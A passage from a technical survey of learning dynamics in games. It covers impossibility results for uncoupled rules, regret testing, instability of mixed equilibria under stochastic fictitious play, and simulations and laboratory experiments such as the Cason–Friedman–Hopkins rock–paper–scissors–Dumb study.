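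If players recall only the latest round, no stationary uncoupled rule guarantees almost-sure convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player who is already best-responding has to stay put, because the others' payoffs might make the current profile the only pure equilibrium. In some games this always leaves too few players free to move. (One round is enough in two-player games where every best reply is unique.)

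Recalling two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium, when one exists, with any number of players. Each player repeats their action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and their own action is a best reply. Otherwise, the player picks an action uniformly at random. Once a pure equilibrium occurs twice in a row, nobody changes action again. Play can get there from any other situation within a few rounds, so it eventually does with probability 1. However, two players with ten actions each and one pure equilibrium need about 10,000 rounds on average, and five such players need about 10 billion.

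For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell aim for an ε-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by deviating. A rule with long but finite recall can make the past frequencies of play converge almost surely to an ε-equilibrium, but it cannot make the players' current probabilities converge in every game.

To see why, take a game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, and suppose the players have played the same profile in every round they can recall. Suppose also that player 1's action in that profile is a best reply to the others' actions. In a second game, player 1 has the same payoffs, but each opponent's action in the profile is best whatever the others do, so the profile is the only equilibrium. Player 1 should mix in the first game and almost never deviate from the profile in the second, but under an uncoupled rule player 1 behaves the same way in both after such a run. These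 runs keep occurring in both games, so the rule must fail in at least one.

The obstacle disappears if players can store a finite amount of information of their own choosing, rather than only the latest rounds. They can then search until they find frequencies that are approximately optimal for everyone, store them, and use them as probabilities from then on.

Players can even search without seeing what their opponents do. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, propose a rule for two-player games that uses only a player's own payoffs:

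1. The player uses one mixed strategy throughout a long block of rounds.
2. In a few randomly selected rounds, the player experiments by choosing an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the block, the player compares the strategy's average payoff with the average that each action earned in the experiments.
4. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise, the player keeps the old one.

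Suppose a player earns 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 otherwise. The player tosses a fair coin, while the opponent chooses heads 80% of the time. The mixed strategy earns about 0.5 per round, and heads earns about 0.8 in the experiments. With a tolerance of 0.1, the player will almost certainly switch.

Foster and Young prove that with suitable parameters, play at any sufficiently late time is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. The players come close to an equilibrium by chance, and then stay because their measured regrets rarely exceed the tolerance. They stay near an equilibrium much longer than they take to find one, but they eventually leave, so play does not converge almost surely. The theorem on finite recall does not apply to this rule because a player's current strategy depends on an earlier random draw as well as on recent play.

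*Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (Germano and Lugosi, working paper 2004) strengthened an earlier version of this result. The players gradually lengthen the blocks and lower the tolerance. After each change, they search only near their current strategies, unless a large regret makes them search everywhere again. The mixed strategies converge almost surely to a single Nash equilibrium in almost every finite game, with any number of players. For the remaining games, Germano and Lugosi prove convergence to an ε-equilibrium and consider exact convergence plausible.

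The players must use the same parameters and start their blocks at the same time. The search is also very slow. For the version with fixed parameters, the bound on the number of rounds is of order (1/ε)^C, where C grows at least in proportion to the total number of actions. If C were 20 for two players with ten actions each, halving ε would multiply the bound by about a million.

Some uncoupled rules can therefore reach equilibrium in general. Hart and Mas-Colell ruled out only smooth deterministic rules that respond just to the current profile, and stationary random rules with limited recall. Mertikopoulos and colleagues overstate this result when they credit Hart and Mas-Colell with showing that no uncoupled rule, "deterministic or stochastic", converges to Nash equilibrium in all games. The random-search rules are not stochastic approximation, however, because the players jump to unrelated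 strategies instead of taking small steps.

### An obstacle that full information does not remove

Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove proved an impossibility theorem that does not depend on uncoupledness, in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022). They consider any deterministic rule under which the current mixed-strategy profile determines the later ones continuously. The players may know everyone's payoffs. In some games, no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent points. A point is chain recurrent if play can return to it by following solutions and making arbitrarily small jumps between them. So if every equilibrium is a rest point of the rule, some profiles that are not equilibria must be chain recurrent too. (Without that requirement, the players could agree on one equilibrium and move straight towards it from everywhere, including from the other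 equilibria.)

A two-player game from Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) shows how this can happen. The table gives a player's payoff for the row action when the opponent chooses the column action.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The pure equilibria are (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next in only one player's action, as does the last from the first. The only other equilibria are the mixtures between neighbours, so the equilibria form a closed loop. If the points of this loop, and no others, were chain recurrent, the loop would be a global attractor. But the space of mixed strategies has no hole, so a loop can't be the global attractor of a continuous motion on it.

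This notion of convergence is stricter than requiring every solution to end at an equilibrium. For example, if the edge of a disc consists of rest points and every interior point moves right, slowing as it nears the edge, then every solution ends at a rest point. But with small jumps, play can travel along the edge back to the left side and then cross the disc again, so every point is chain recurrent. As in the earlier example of motion around a circle, noise with shrinking steps may be too weak to complete the circuit.

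In a monotone game the set of equilibria is convex, so it cannot form a loop. In games that do have a loop of equilibria, most small changes in the payoffs break it. However, Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to ε-equilibria, for sufficiently small ε, in a set of games with positive measure, so the problem is not limited to exceptional payoffs.

For typical games and exact equilibria, the obstacle may instead be computational. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game has a convergent rule whose individual steps are easy to compute, then P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, so P = PPAD would imply that equilibria can be found efficiently.

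### Why noise drives play away from unstable equilibria

An equilibrium of the game can be an unstable rest point of the mean dynamics. Without noise, players who start exactly there stay there. To see what noise does, consider one variable with an unstable rest point at 0 and steps of 1/n:

x_{n+1} = x_n + (x_n + w_n)/n.

Working through the rounds one by one gives

x_{n+1} = (n + 1)(x_1 + w_1/2 + w_2/6 + … + w_n/(n(n + 1))).

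If the errors w_n are independent coin tosses of ±1, the sum in brackets converges to a random number. x_n can approach 0 only if that number is zero, which has probability zero. Otherwise, the distance from the rest point eventually grows in proportion to n. The early errors matter most because the instability has the longest time to amplify them.

In 1990, Robin Pemantle proved a general theorem giving conditions under which play converges to an unstable rest point with probability zero. Benaïm and Hirsch apply it to games. The theorem covers Robbins–Monro rules with steps of 1/n and bounded martingale-difference noise. The mean dynamics must be twice continuously differentiable near the rest point, and at least one eigenvalue there must have a positive real part. The noise w_n must also push play in every direction, meaning that for each direction θ, the expected value of max(0, ⟨w_n,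 θ⟩) must stay above some positive constant whenever play is near the rest point.

Benaïm and Hirsch note that noise in the unstable directions is enough to prevent convergence to an unstable equilibrium. In the earlier game, two players both receive x_1x_2 and choose actions between −1 and 1. Gradient play at the equilibrium (0, 0) is unstable along the line x_1 = x_2 and stable along x_1 = −x_2. If the players' errors are independent coin tosses, play almost surely does not converge to (0, 0). But if the errors are always opposite, such as +1 and −1, and play starts at (0.5, −0.5), the sum of the actions stays at zero, the noise affects only their difference, and play converges to the unstable equilibrium.

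The condition also fails if the noise vanishes at the rest point. This is how the reward–inaction automaton described earlier can settle on an inferior action. Its choices become less random as the probability of that action approaches 1. In stochastic fictitious play, the payoff shocks keep the noise from vanishing if they give every combination of actions a positive probability at the equilibrium.

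### Mixed equilibria in stochastic fictitious play

Benaïm and Hirsch use Pemantle's theorem to explain the cycling in Jordan's game. In their version, success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and the players use stochastic fictitious play. At the only rest point, every player again chooses each action with probability ½. Its stability depends on how often the payoff shocks are small enough for a slight change in beliefs to change a player's choice.

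With logit choice, the eigenvalues at the rest point are −1 − 1/η and

−1 + (½ ± 0.87i)/η.

The pair has a positive real part when η is below ½, and the past frequencies then have probability 0 of converging to the rest point. They almost surely end up following one of finitely many cycles. For example, with η = ¼ a small deviation grows in proportion to the round number, and the number of completed rounds multiplies by about 6 during each lap near the equilibrium. If η is above ½, the frequencies converge almost surely. They converge for every η in matching pennies, which is a two-player zero-sum game, but Jordan's game has three players and is not a potential game.

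Equilibria can also be unstable in two-player games with more than two actions. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, show that, for small perturbations, an isolated fully mixed equilibrium is stable under every version of the perturbed best-response dynamics dz/dt = B(z) − z only if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. The versions differ in the convex penalty that smooths the best responses. A game is rescaled zero-sum if one can make it zero-sum by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. Neither change affects a player's best replies.

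The proof linearises the dynamics near the equilibrium, which gives a matrix of the form M/η − I. M depends on the payoffs and the curvature of the penalties, and η measures the size of the perturbation. The diagonal of M is zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. If M has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, then so does M/η − I when η is small. In a rescaled zero-sum game, all the eigenvalues of M have real part zero whatever the penalties. In any other game with an isolated fully mixed equilibrium, some choice of penalties gives M an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

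Rock–paper–scissors is zero-sum when a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −1, and its mixed equilibrium is then stable under logit choice for every η. If a loss has payoff −2 instead, the largest real part of the eigenvalues is 1/(6η) − 1, so the equilibrium is unstable when η is below 1/6.

Outside the zero-sum class, the stability of a mixed equilibrium can depend on the penalty, as Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg found in games with three actions per player. The theorem does not imply instability under every version. In rescaled partnership games, where the same kind of rescaling can make the players' payoffs identical, fully mixed isolated equilibria are unstable under every version if the perturbation is small. Hofbauer and Hopkins's proof of the theorem also relies on a free choice of penalties. Random payoff shocks generate only some of these penalties, and Hofbauer and Hopkins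 conjecture but do not prove that the theorem holds for that smaller class.

Even with two players and two actions, convergence depends on how people respond to the past. *Learning Equilibria in Games Played by Heterogeneous Populations* (Kaniovski, Kryazhimskii and Young, 1997) studies two populations whose members usually best-respond to a sample of the other side's past actions but sometimes imitate their own side. Play can cycle no matter how rare the imitators are. The earlier proof that rules out cycles doesn't apply here because it requires each side's choices to depend only on the other side's past actions, and imitators copy their own side.

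### Cycles in slightly perturbed zero-sum games

Extragradient with a larger trial step prevents circling in the bilinear game, but a small change in the payoffs can bring it back. Mertikopoulos and colleagues report that gradient, extragradient and related optimistic methods may then converge to a limit cycle that contains no critical point. They cite, among other work, a 2021 paper by Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher on min-max (two-player zero-sum) games.

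The following game shows how such a cycle arises. Let u_1 = −u_2 and

u_2 = x_1x_2 + ε(−x_2²/2 + x_2⁴/2 − 2x_2⁶/15),

where ε is small. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and there are no other critical points. Without the term in ε, the mean dynamics move in circles around it. The extra term changes the squared distance D slowly. Averaged over a lap, the rate is approximately

dD/dt = −(ε/2)D(D − 1)(D − 2).

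If play starts less than 1 unit from the equilibrium, it spirals inwards. If it starts further away, it approaches a cycle with a radius of about 1.41. The size of ε affects how long this takes but hardly changes the radius.

The extragradient method does not solve this problem when the steps shrink, because the inward pull from looking ahead shrinks with the trial step while the outward push between the radii 1 and 1.41 stays equally strong. With small steps and bounded noise, play that starts near the cycle is therefore very likely to stay there. The convergence theorems for monotone games do not apply because player 2's payoff is not concave in x_2.

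The non-convergence results differ in how many rules they cover, and in which condition of the positive theorems fails.

| Result | Rules it covers | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003 | all smooth, deterministic uncoupled rules based on the current profile | a restricted class of games, such as monotone games |
| Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006 | all stationary uncoupled rules with one-round recall (pure equilibria) or finite recall (current mixed strategies) | a restricted class of games |
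| *Nash, Conley, and Computation* | all continuous deterministic rules based on the current profile, even coupled ones, if every equilibrium is a rest point | a convex set of equilibria, as in monotone games |
| Pemantle's theorem | Robbins–Monro rules with steps of 1/n and noise in the unstable directions | a pull towards the equilibrium from all nearby profiles |
| Jordan's game with small shocks | stochastic fictitious play | a potential, or two players with opposed payoffs |
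| Hofbauer and Hopkins | at least one version of the perturbed best-response dynamics in each game | a zero-sum structure after rescaling |
| Perturbed bilinear game | gradient play and extragradient with shrinking steps | payoffs concave in the player's own action |

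## Simulations and laboratory experiments

Convergence theorems usually do not show how play behaves in the early rounds or which of several convergent methods is fastest in a given game. Simulations can answer these questions for particular games. Experiments with people test whether anyone learns in the way the theorems assume.

### Simulated networks and markets

Lei and Shanbhag simulated their scheme in which one randomly chosen player at a time computes an approximate proximal best response. Their first test is a congestion game with eight users sending traffic over a network of 12 links. A user with flow rate x gains ξ ln(1 + x + ζ), where ξ is uniform between 10 and 12 and ζ is uniform between 0 and 1, and pays for each link on its path at a price that rises with the link's total load. Users see each other's flow rates with a delay of up to four rounds. A user's k-th update takes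 k³ inner gradient steps, enough for the convergence theorem to apply. In a single plotted run the flow rates settle down, and the gap, averaged over 50 runs, falls towards zero.

In Lei and Shanbhag's second test, 13 firms sell in seven markets with linear demand. The demand shock in each market is uniformly distributed between plus and minus one eighth of the price at zero sales. The firms do not know the demand curves and estimate them from independent data on past sales. Lei and Shanbhag compared their best-response scheme, without delays, with a version of gradient play in which one firm moves at a time and uses step size k^−0.6 on its k-th move. To reach the same accuracy, averaged over 50 runs, the best-response scheme needed about 10 times as many gradient steps but about 500 times less communication, because a firm looks up its rivals' quantities only once per update. The best-response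 scheme is therefore faster if looking up the rivals' quantities takes longer than about nine gradient steps, a threshold that the convergence theorem does not provide.

Lei and Shanbhag also ran the market game with delays of up to four rounds, and it converged although it probably did not meet the theorem's conditions. With such delays, the proof requires the penalty on changes to exceed about 7.4 times the Lipschitz constant of the players' gradients. The penalty was 5, so the demand slope would have to be below 0.34 in a market with one seller, and lower still in a market with more. They drew the seven slopes uniformly from between 0.2 and 0.4, and the chance that all seven are below 0.34 is only about 7%. The condition on the penalty thus seems stricter than necessary, at least in this game.

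Franci and Grammatico tested their relaxed forward–backward method on a market game with 20 firms, seven markets and a capacity limit in each market. All the methods they compared used constant steps and growing samples. The relaxed method was faster than extragradient but slower than the plain forward–backward method. The plain method had failed in their bilinear test, so a ranking from one game may not hold in another. A fourth method, forward–backward–forward, did not converge, which Franci and Grammatico attribute to the payoff gradient not being Lipschitz in this game. Their own theorem also assumes a Lipschitz gradient, so it does not apply here. They set each method's step to half the smallest value they found that made it unstable, which firms in a real market could hardly do.

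### Why finite runs cannot confirm almost-sure convergence

No finite run can demonstrate almost-sure convergence, although Lei and Shanbhag describe their plots of single runs as doing so. Convergence depends on all the rounds that come later. Suppose the two firms of the running example use steps of 1/n, while another pair uses the same steps for a million rounds and then keeps its step at one millionth. If both pairs face the same shocks, they play identically for a million rounds, but only the first pair converges.

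A flattening curve is also weak evidence of convergence, because shrinking steps slow play down whether or not it is near an equilibrium, as the circling in the bilinear game showed.

More runs give a better estimate of how often play converges, but they do not establish that it converges with probability 1. If 50 out of 50 runs end near equilibrium, a failure rate of almost 6% is still compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. An average over runs, such as the mean gap in the congestion game, is evidence only about convergence in mean.

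Simulation is well suited to comparing step sizes that satisfy the same theorem, as Yousefian and colleagues did in a bandwidth-sharing test, and to studying theorems about long-run frequencies. Lotidis and colleagues ran exponential weights with a constant step in two zero-sum games, one bilinear and one strongly monotone, and plotted how often play visited each part of the action sets. In the strongly monotone game, their theorem bounds this frequency, which a long run can estimate.

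### Average play around an unstable equilibrium

Experimenters can see people's actions but not the probabilities with which they choose them, so average play is the easiest thing to compare with theory. When a mixed equilibrium is unstable, stochastic fictitious play can cycle forever. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) showed in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* that average play can still converge in this case if players give more weight to recent rounds, so theory can still predict it.

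In a version of rock–paper–scissors where a tie is worth 90, a win 120 and a loss 0, the mixed equilibrium is unstable because losing instead of tying lowers the payoff by 90, while winning instead of tying raises it by only 30. Suppose a large population shares the same beliefs and always plays the best response to them. While everyone plays paper, the believed probability that the next opponent will play paper rises until scissors becomes the best response and everyone switches. The population later switches to rock in the same way, and then back to paper. Beliefs approach a triangular cycle called a Shapley polygon, after Lloyd Shapley, who discovered such cycles in 1964. On this triangle, the believed probability of each action ranges from 1/13 to 9/13.

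Players repeat one action for a spell, during which the weight of all earlier evidence falls to a third. If beliefs are plain averages of past play (steps of 1/n), the number of rounds must triple during each spell. A spell of paper that begins after round 10 lasts until round 30, followed by scissors until round 90 and rock until round 270. Each spell makes up two thirds of the history by the time it ends, so average play never settles. With a constant step of 0.2, old evidence loses a fifth of its weight every round, so each spell lasts about five rounds. Average play then converges, in this example to one third for each action.

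As the step and the payoff shocks shrink to zero, this average approaches the time average of the Shapley polygon, which Benaïm and colleagues call the TASP. Their theorem covers monocyclic games, which generalise rock–paper–scissors. In these games, if a tie counts as zero, each action has a positive payoff against exactly one other action and a negative payoff against all the rest, and the winning pairs form a single cycle. A fully mixed equilibrium is unstable in such a game if its expected payoff is negative. In the example, that payoff is (0 + 30 − 90)/3 = −20.

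The TASP is often hard to tell apart from the equilibrium. In one game, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, while the TASP probabilities are 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37. This closeness could explain earlier market experiments in which prices kept cycling although their overall distribution was close to the mixed equilibrium. A clear test requires a game in which the two predictions are far apart.

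### An experiment with a fourth action

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) added a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb pays 90 against rock, paper or scissors and 0 against itself, while the other three actions pay 20 against it. It is never the best reply to a single known action, but it does well against opponents who are hard to predict.

The experiment used two versions of the game. In the unstable version, a tie between two of the original actions pays 90 and a win pays 120, as above. In the stable version, a tie pays 60 and a win pays 150. A loss pays 0 in both. Both versions have the same unique equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each other action one sixth of the time, and earn 45 on average.

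If players learn by fictitious play with a constant step size, play in the stable game should approach this equilibrium. In the unstable game, it should approach the cycle of rock, paper and scissors, in which nobody chooses Dumb. Players would be better off on the cycle because they would all choose the same action at the same time, earning 90 from ties.

With payoff shocks, the prediction depends on the size of the shocks. The rest points of stochastic fictitious play, which experimental economists call quantal response equilibria, put a probability of between 25% and 50% on Dumb and are identical in the two games. In the unstable game, however, the rest point repels play if the shocks are small enough. Higher stakes make shocks of a given size matter less, so raising the stakes should move play further from equilibrium in the unstable game and closer to it in the stable one.

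Cason and colleagues ran three sessions of 12 subjects for each combination of game and stakes, for a total of 144 subjects. The stakes were either $5 or $2 per 100 points. Subjects played 80 rounds, each against a randomly chosen opponent. Before each round, they reported their beliefs about the opponent's choice. Afterwards, they saw the opponent's action, their own payoff and how many of the 12 subjects had chosen each action.

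| Share of Dumb | Unstable, high stakes | Unstable, low stakes | Stable, high stakes | Stable, low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fictitious play with a small constant step, no shocks | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Observed, all rounds | 26% | 37% | 38% | 42% |
| Observed, last five rounds | 36% | 44% | 43% | 43% |

As predicted, subjects chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high stakes. Cason and colleagues estimated its long-run share there at 26%, the only estimate that differed significantly from 50%. The difference between the two games was significant only at high stakes. Reported beliefs also kept moving in the unstable game with high stakes. Their average change between consecutive rounds was 2% smaller in the second half than in the first, compared with 20% to 27% smaller in the other treatments.

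Six further sessions, all with high stakes, lasted 160 rounds and involved 72 new subjects. The estimated long-run share of Dumb was about 32% in the unstable game and 56% in the stable one. This difference was again significant, and equilibrium theory cannot explain it because the two games have the same Nash equilibrium and the same quantal response equilibria.

### What the data do not match

The share of Dumb never approached zero. In the 80-round sessions it rose over time in every treatment, and in the second half of the long unstable sessions it stayed between 33% and 40%. Higher stakes did not bring play closer to equilibrium in the stable game either.

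The weak incentive to avoid Dumb may be part of the explanation. On the theoretical cycle, the best of the other three actions has an expected payoff of exactly 90 given the players' beliefs, the same as Dumb. Even small payoff shocks would therefore keep some players choosing Dumb.

The estimated shocks were large. Cason and colleagues measured how strongly choices respond to payoffs by λ, the inverse of the shock size η in the logit formula. The equilibrium of the unstable game repels play only if λ is above about 0.17, where an extra 10 points of expected payoff make an action 5.5 times as likely. When they fitted stochastic fictitious play to the choices, they estimated λ at between 0.012 and 0.030, so the same 10 points make an action at most 1.35 times as likely. At these values, the two games should lead to the same behaviour, with subjects choosing Dumb 27% to 30% of the time, but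 subjects in the stable game chose it about 40% of the time.

The theory describes a large population with common beliefs in the limit of many rounds, but each session had only 12 people and 80 rounds. Cason and colleagues therefore simulated 12 artificial players for 80 rounds, with a constant step of 0.2. In the simulations, the two games began to differ at a λ below 0.17, which may account for some of the observed difference.

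Subjects also seem to have learned from different information than fictitious play assumes. A more flexible model, experience-weighted attraction, includes a weight for the payoffs a player would have earned from actions not chosen. This weight is 1 in fictitious play, but the estimate was 0 in all four treatments. So subjects behaved as if they learned only from the payoffs they received, even though they had enough information to work out the others. Compared with a model in which everyone picks each action with probability ¼, fictitious play improves the log-likelihood by only 2% to 4%, while the flexible model improves it by 19% to 25%. But simple reinforcement learning does not explain the main result either, because in simulations it produced about the same share of Dumb in both games, 30% to 35%.

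### Do people use shrinking or constant steps?

Benaïm and colleagues report that most earlier experimental work found a better fit when learning models gave recent rounds more weight, which corresponds to a constant step. The evidence from the four-action games is mixed:

- In the fitted version of fictitious play, old observations lost no weight in the stable game and 0.3% per round in the unstable game with low stakes. Such beliefs are essentially plain averages, with steps of about 1/n.
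- In the unstable game with high stakes the estimated loss was 17% per round, but with a standard error of 11 percentage points.
- For 92 of the 144 subjects, the beliefs they reported fitted best with equal weights on all past rounds.
- In the flexible model, which fits the choices much better, the influence of past payoffs fades by 7% to 12% per round.

These results are compatible if people average the whole past when they predict others but rely on recent payoffs when they choose. Cason and colleagues caution that the estimates of the weights are imprecise because subjects responded so weakly to payoffs. The sessions were also too short to show whether average play would ever settle. With steps of 1/n, the number of rounds triples with every spell, so 80 rounds contain only about four spells, little more than one lap of the cycle.

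### Prices and congested roads

Few experiments have tested these predictions. The literature search in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* found only three other experiments with people on similar games. Cason and colleagues mention two earlier comparisons of stable and unstable three-action games, neither of which found strong differences.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, later moved the test to a market, using a continuous-time pricing game whose only equilibrium is a distribution of prices. Prices were close to this equilibrium when theory predicted it was stable, but shifted towards the upper part of the equilibrium range when theory predicted it was unstable. This agrees with the main result of the earlier experiment, that average play is further from equilibrium when the equilibrium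 is unstable.

Route choice is closer to the settings of the theorems, because a game between drivers who slow each other down equally is a potential game. Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, in *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, had groups of 18 subjects choose between a main road and a side road in each of 200 rounds. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road. In six sessions drivers learned only their own travel time, which is payoff-based feedback, and in six others they learned the travel times on both roads. The average number of drivers on each road was very close to equilibrium in both treatments, but fluctuations persisted to the end and were smaller when drivers saw both travel times. *Experimental analysis of dynamic route choice behavior*, which asked people about hypothetical trips on two parallel routes, also found that traffic did not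 easily settle at an equilibrium.

Persistent fluctuations do not necessarily mean that learning has failed. If each of the 18 drivers independently took the main road with probability ⅔, the number on it would keep fluctuating around a mean of 12, with a standard deviation of 2. Stochastic fictitious play can produce this outcome if the payoff shocks are large. If the shocks are small and each driver learns separately, the equilibrium in which all drivers mix is unstable, and most drivers should eventually settle on one road each. Distinguishing these cases requires data on individual drivers' choices as well as the totals.

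In these experiments, the only randomness in a subject's payoff came from other people's choices. In *Travelers' Day-to-Day Route Choice Behavior with Real-Time Information*, Lu, Gao and colleagues added random events in the environment. Their subjects chose routes on 120 simulated days in a network where incidents sometimes reduced capacity, and only one group received real-time information about a probable incident. If incidents are independent across days, the drivers without information face an i.i.d. environment of the kind most theorems assume. The informed drivers can respond to warnings, so an equilibrium for them consists of one choice for days with a warning and another for days without. Lu and colleagues fitted the subjects' choices with a reinforcement learning model that discounts earlier experience, as a constant step size does.
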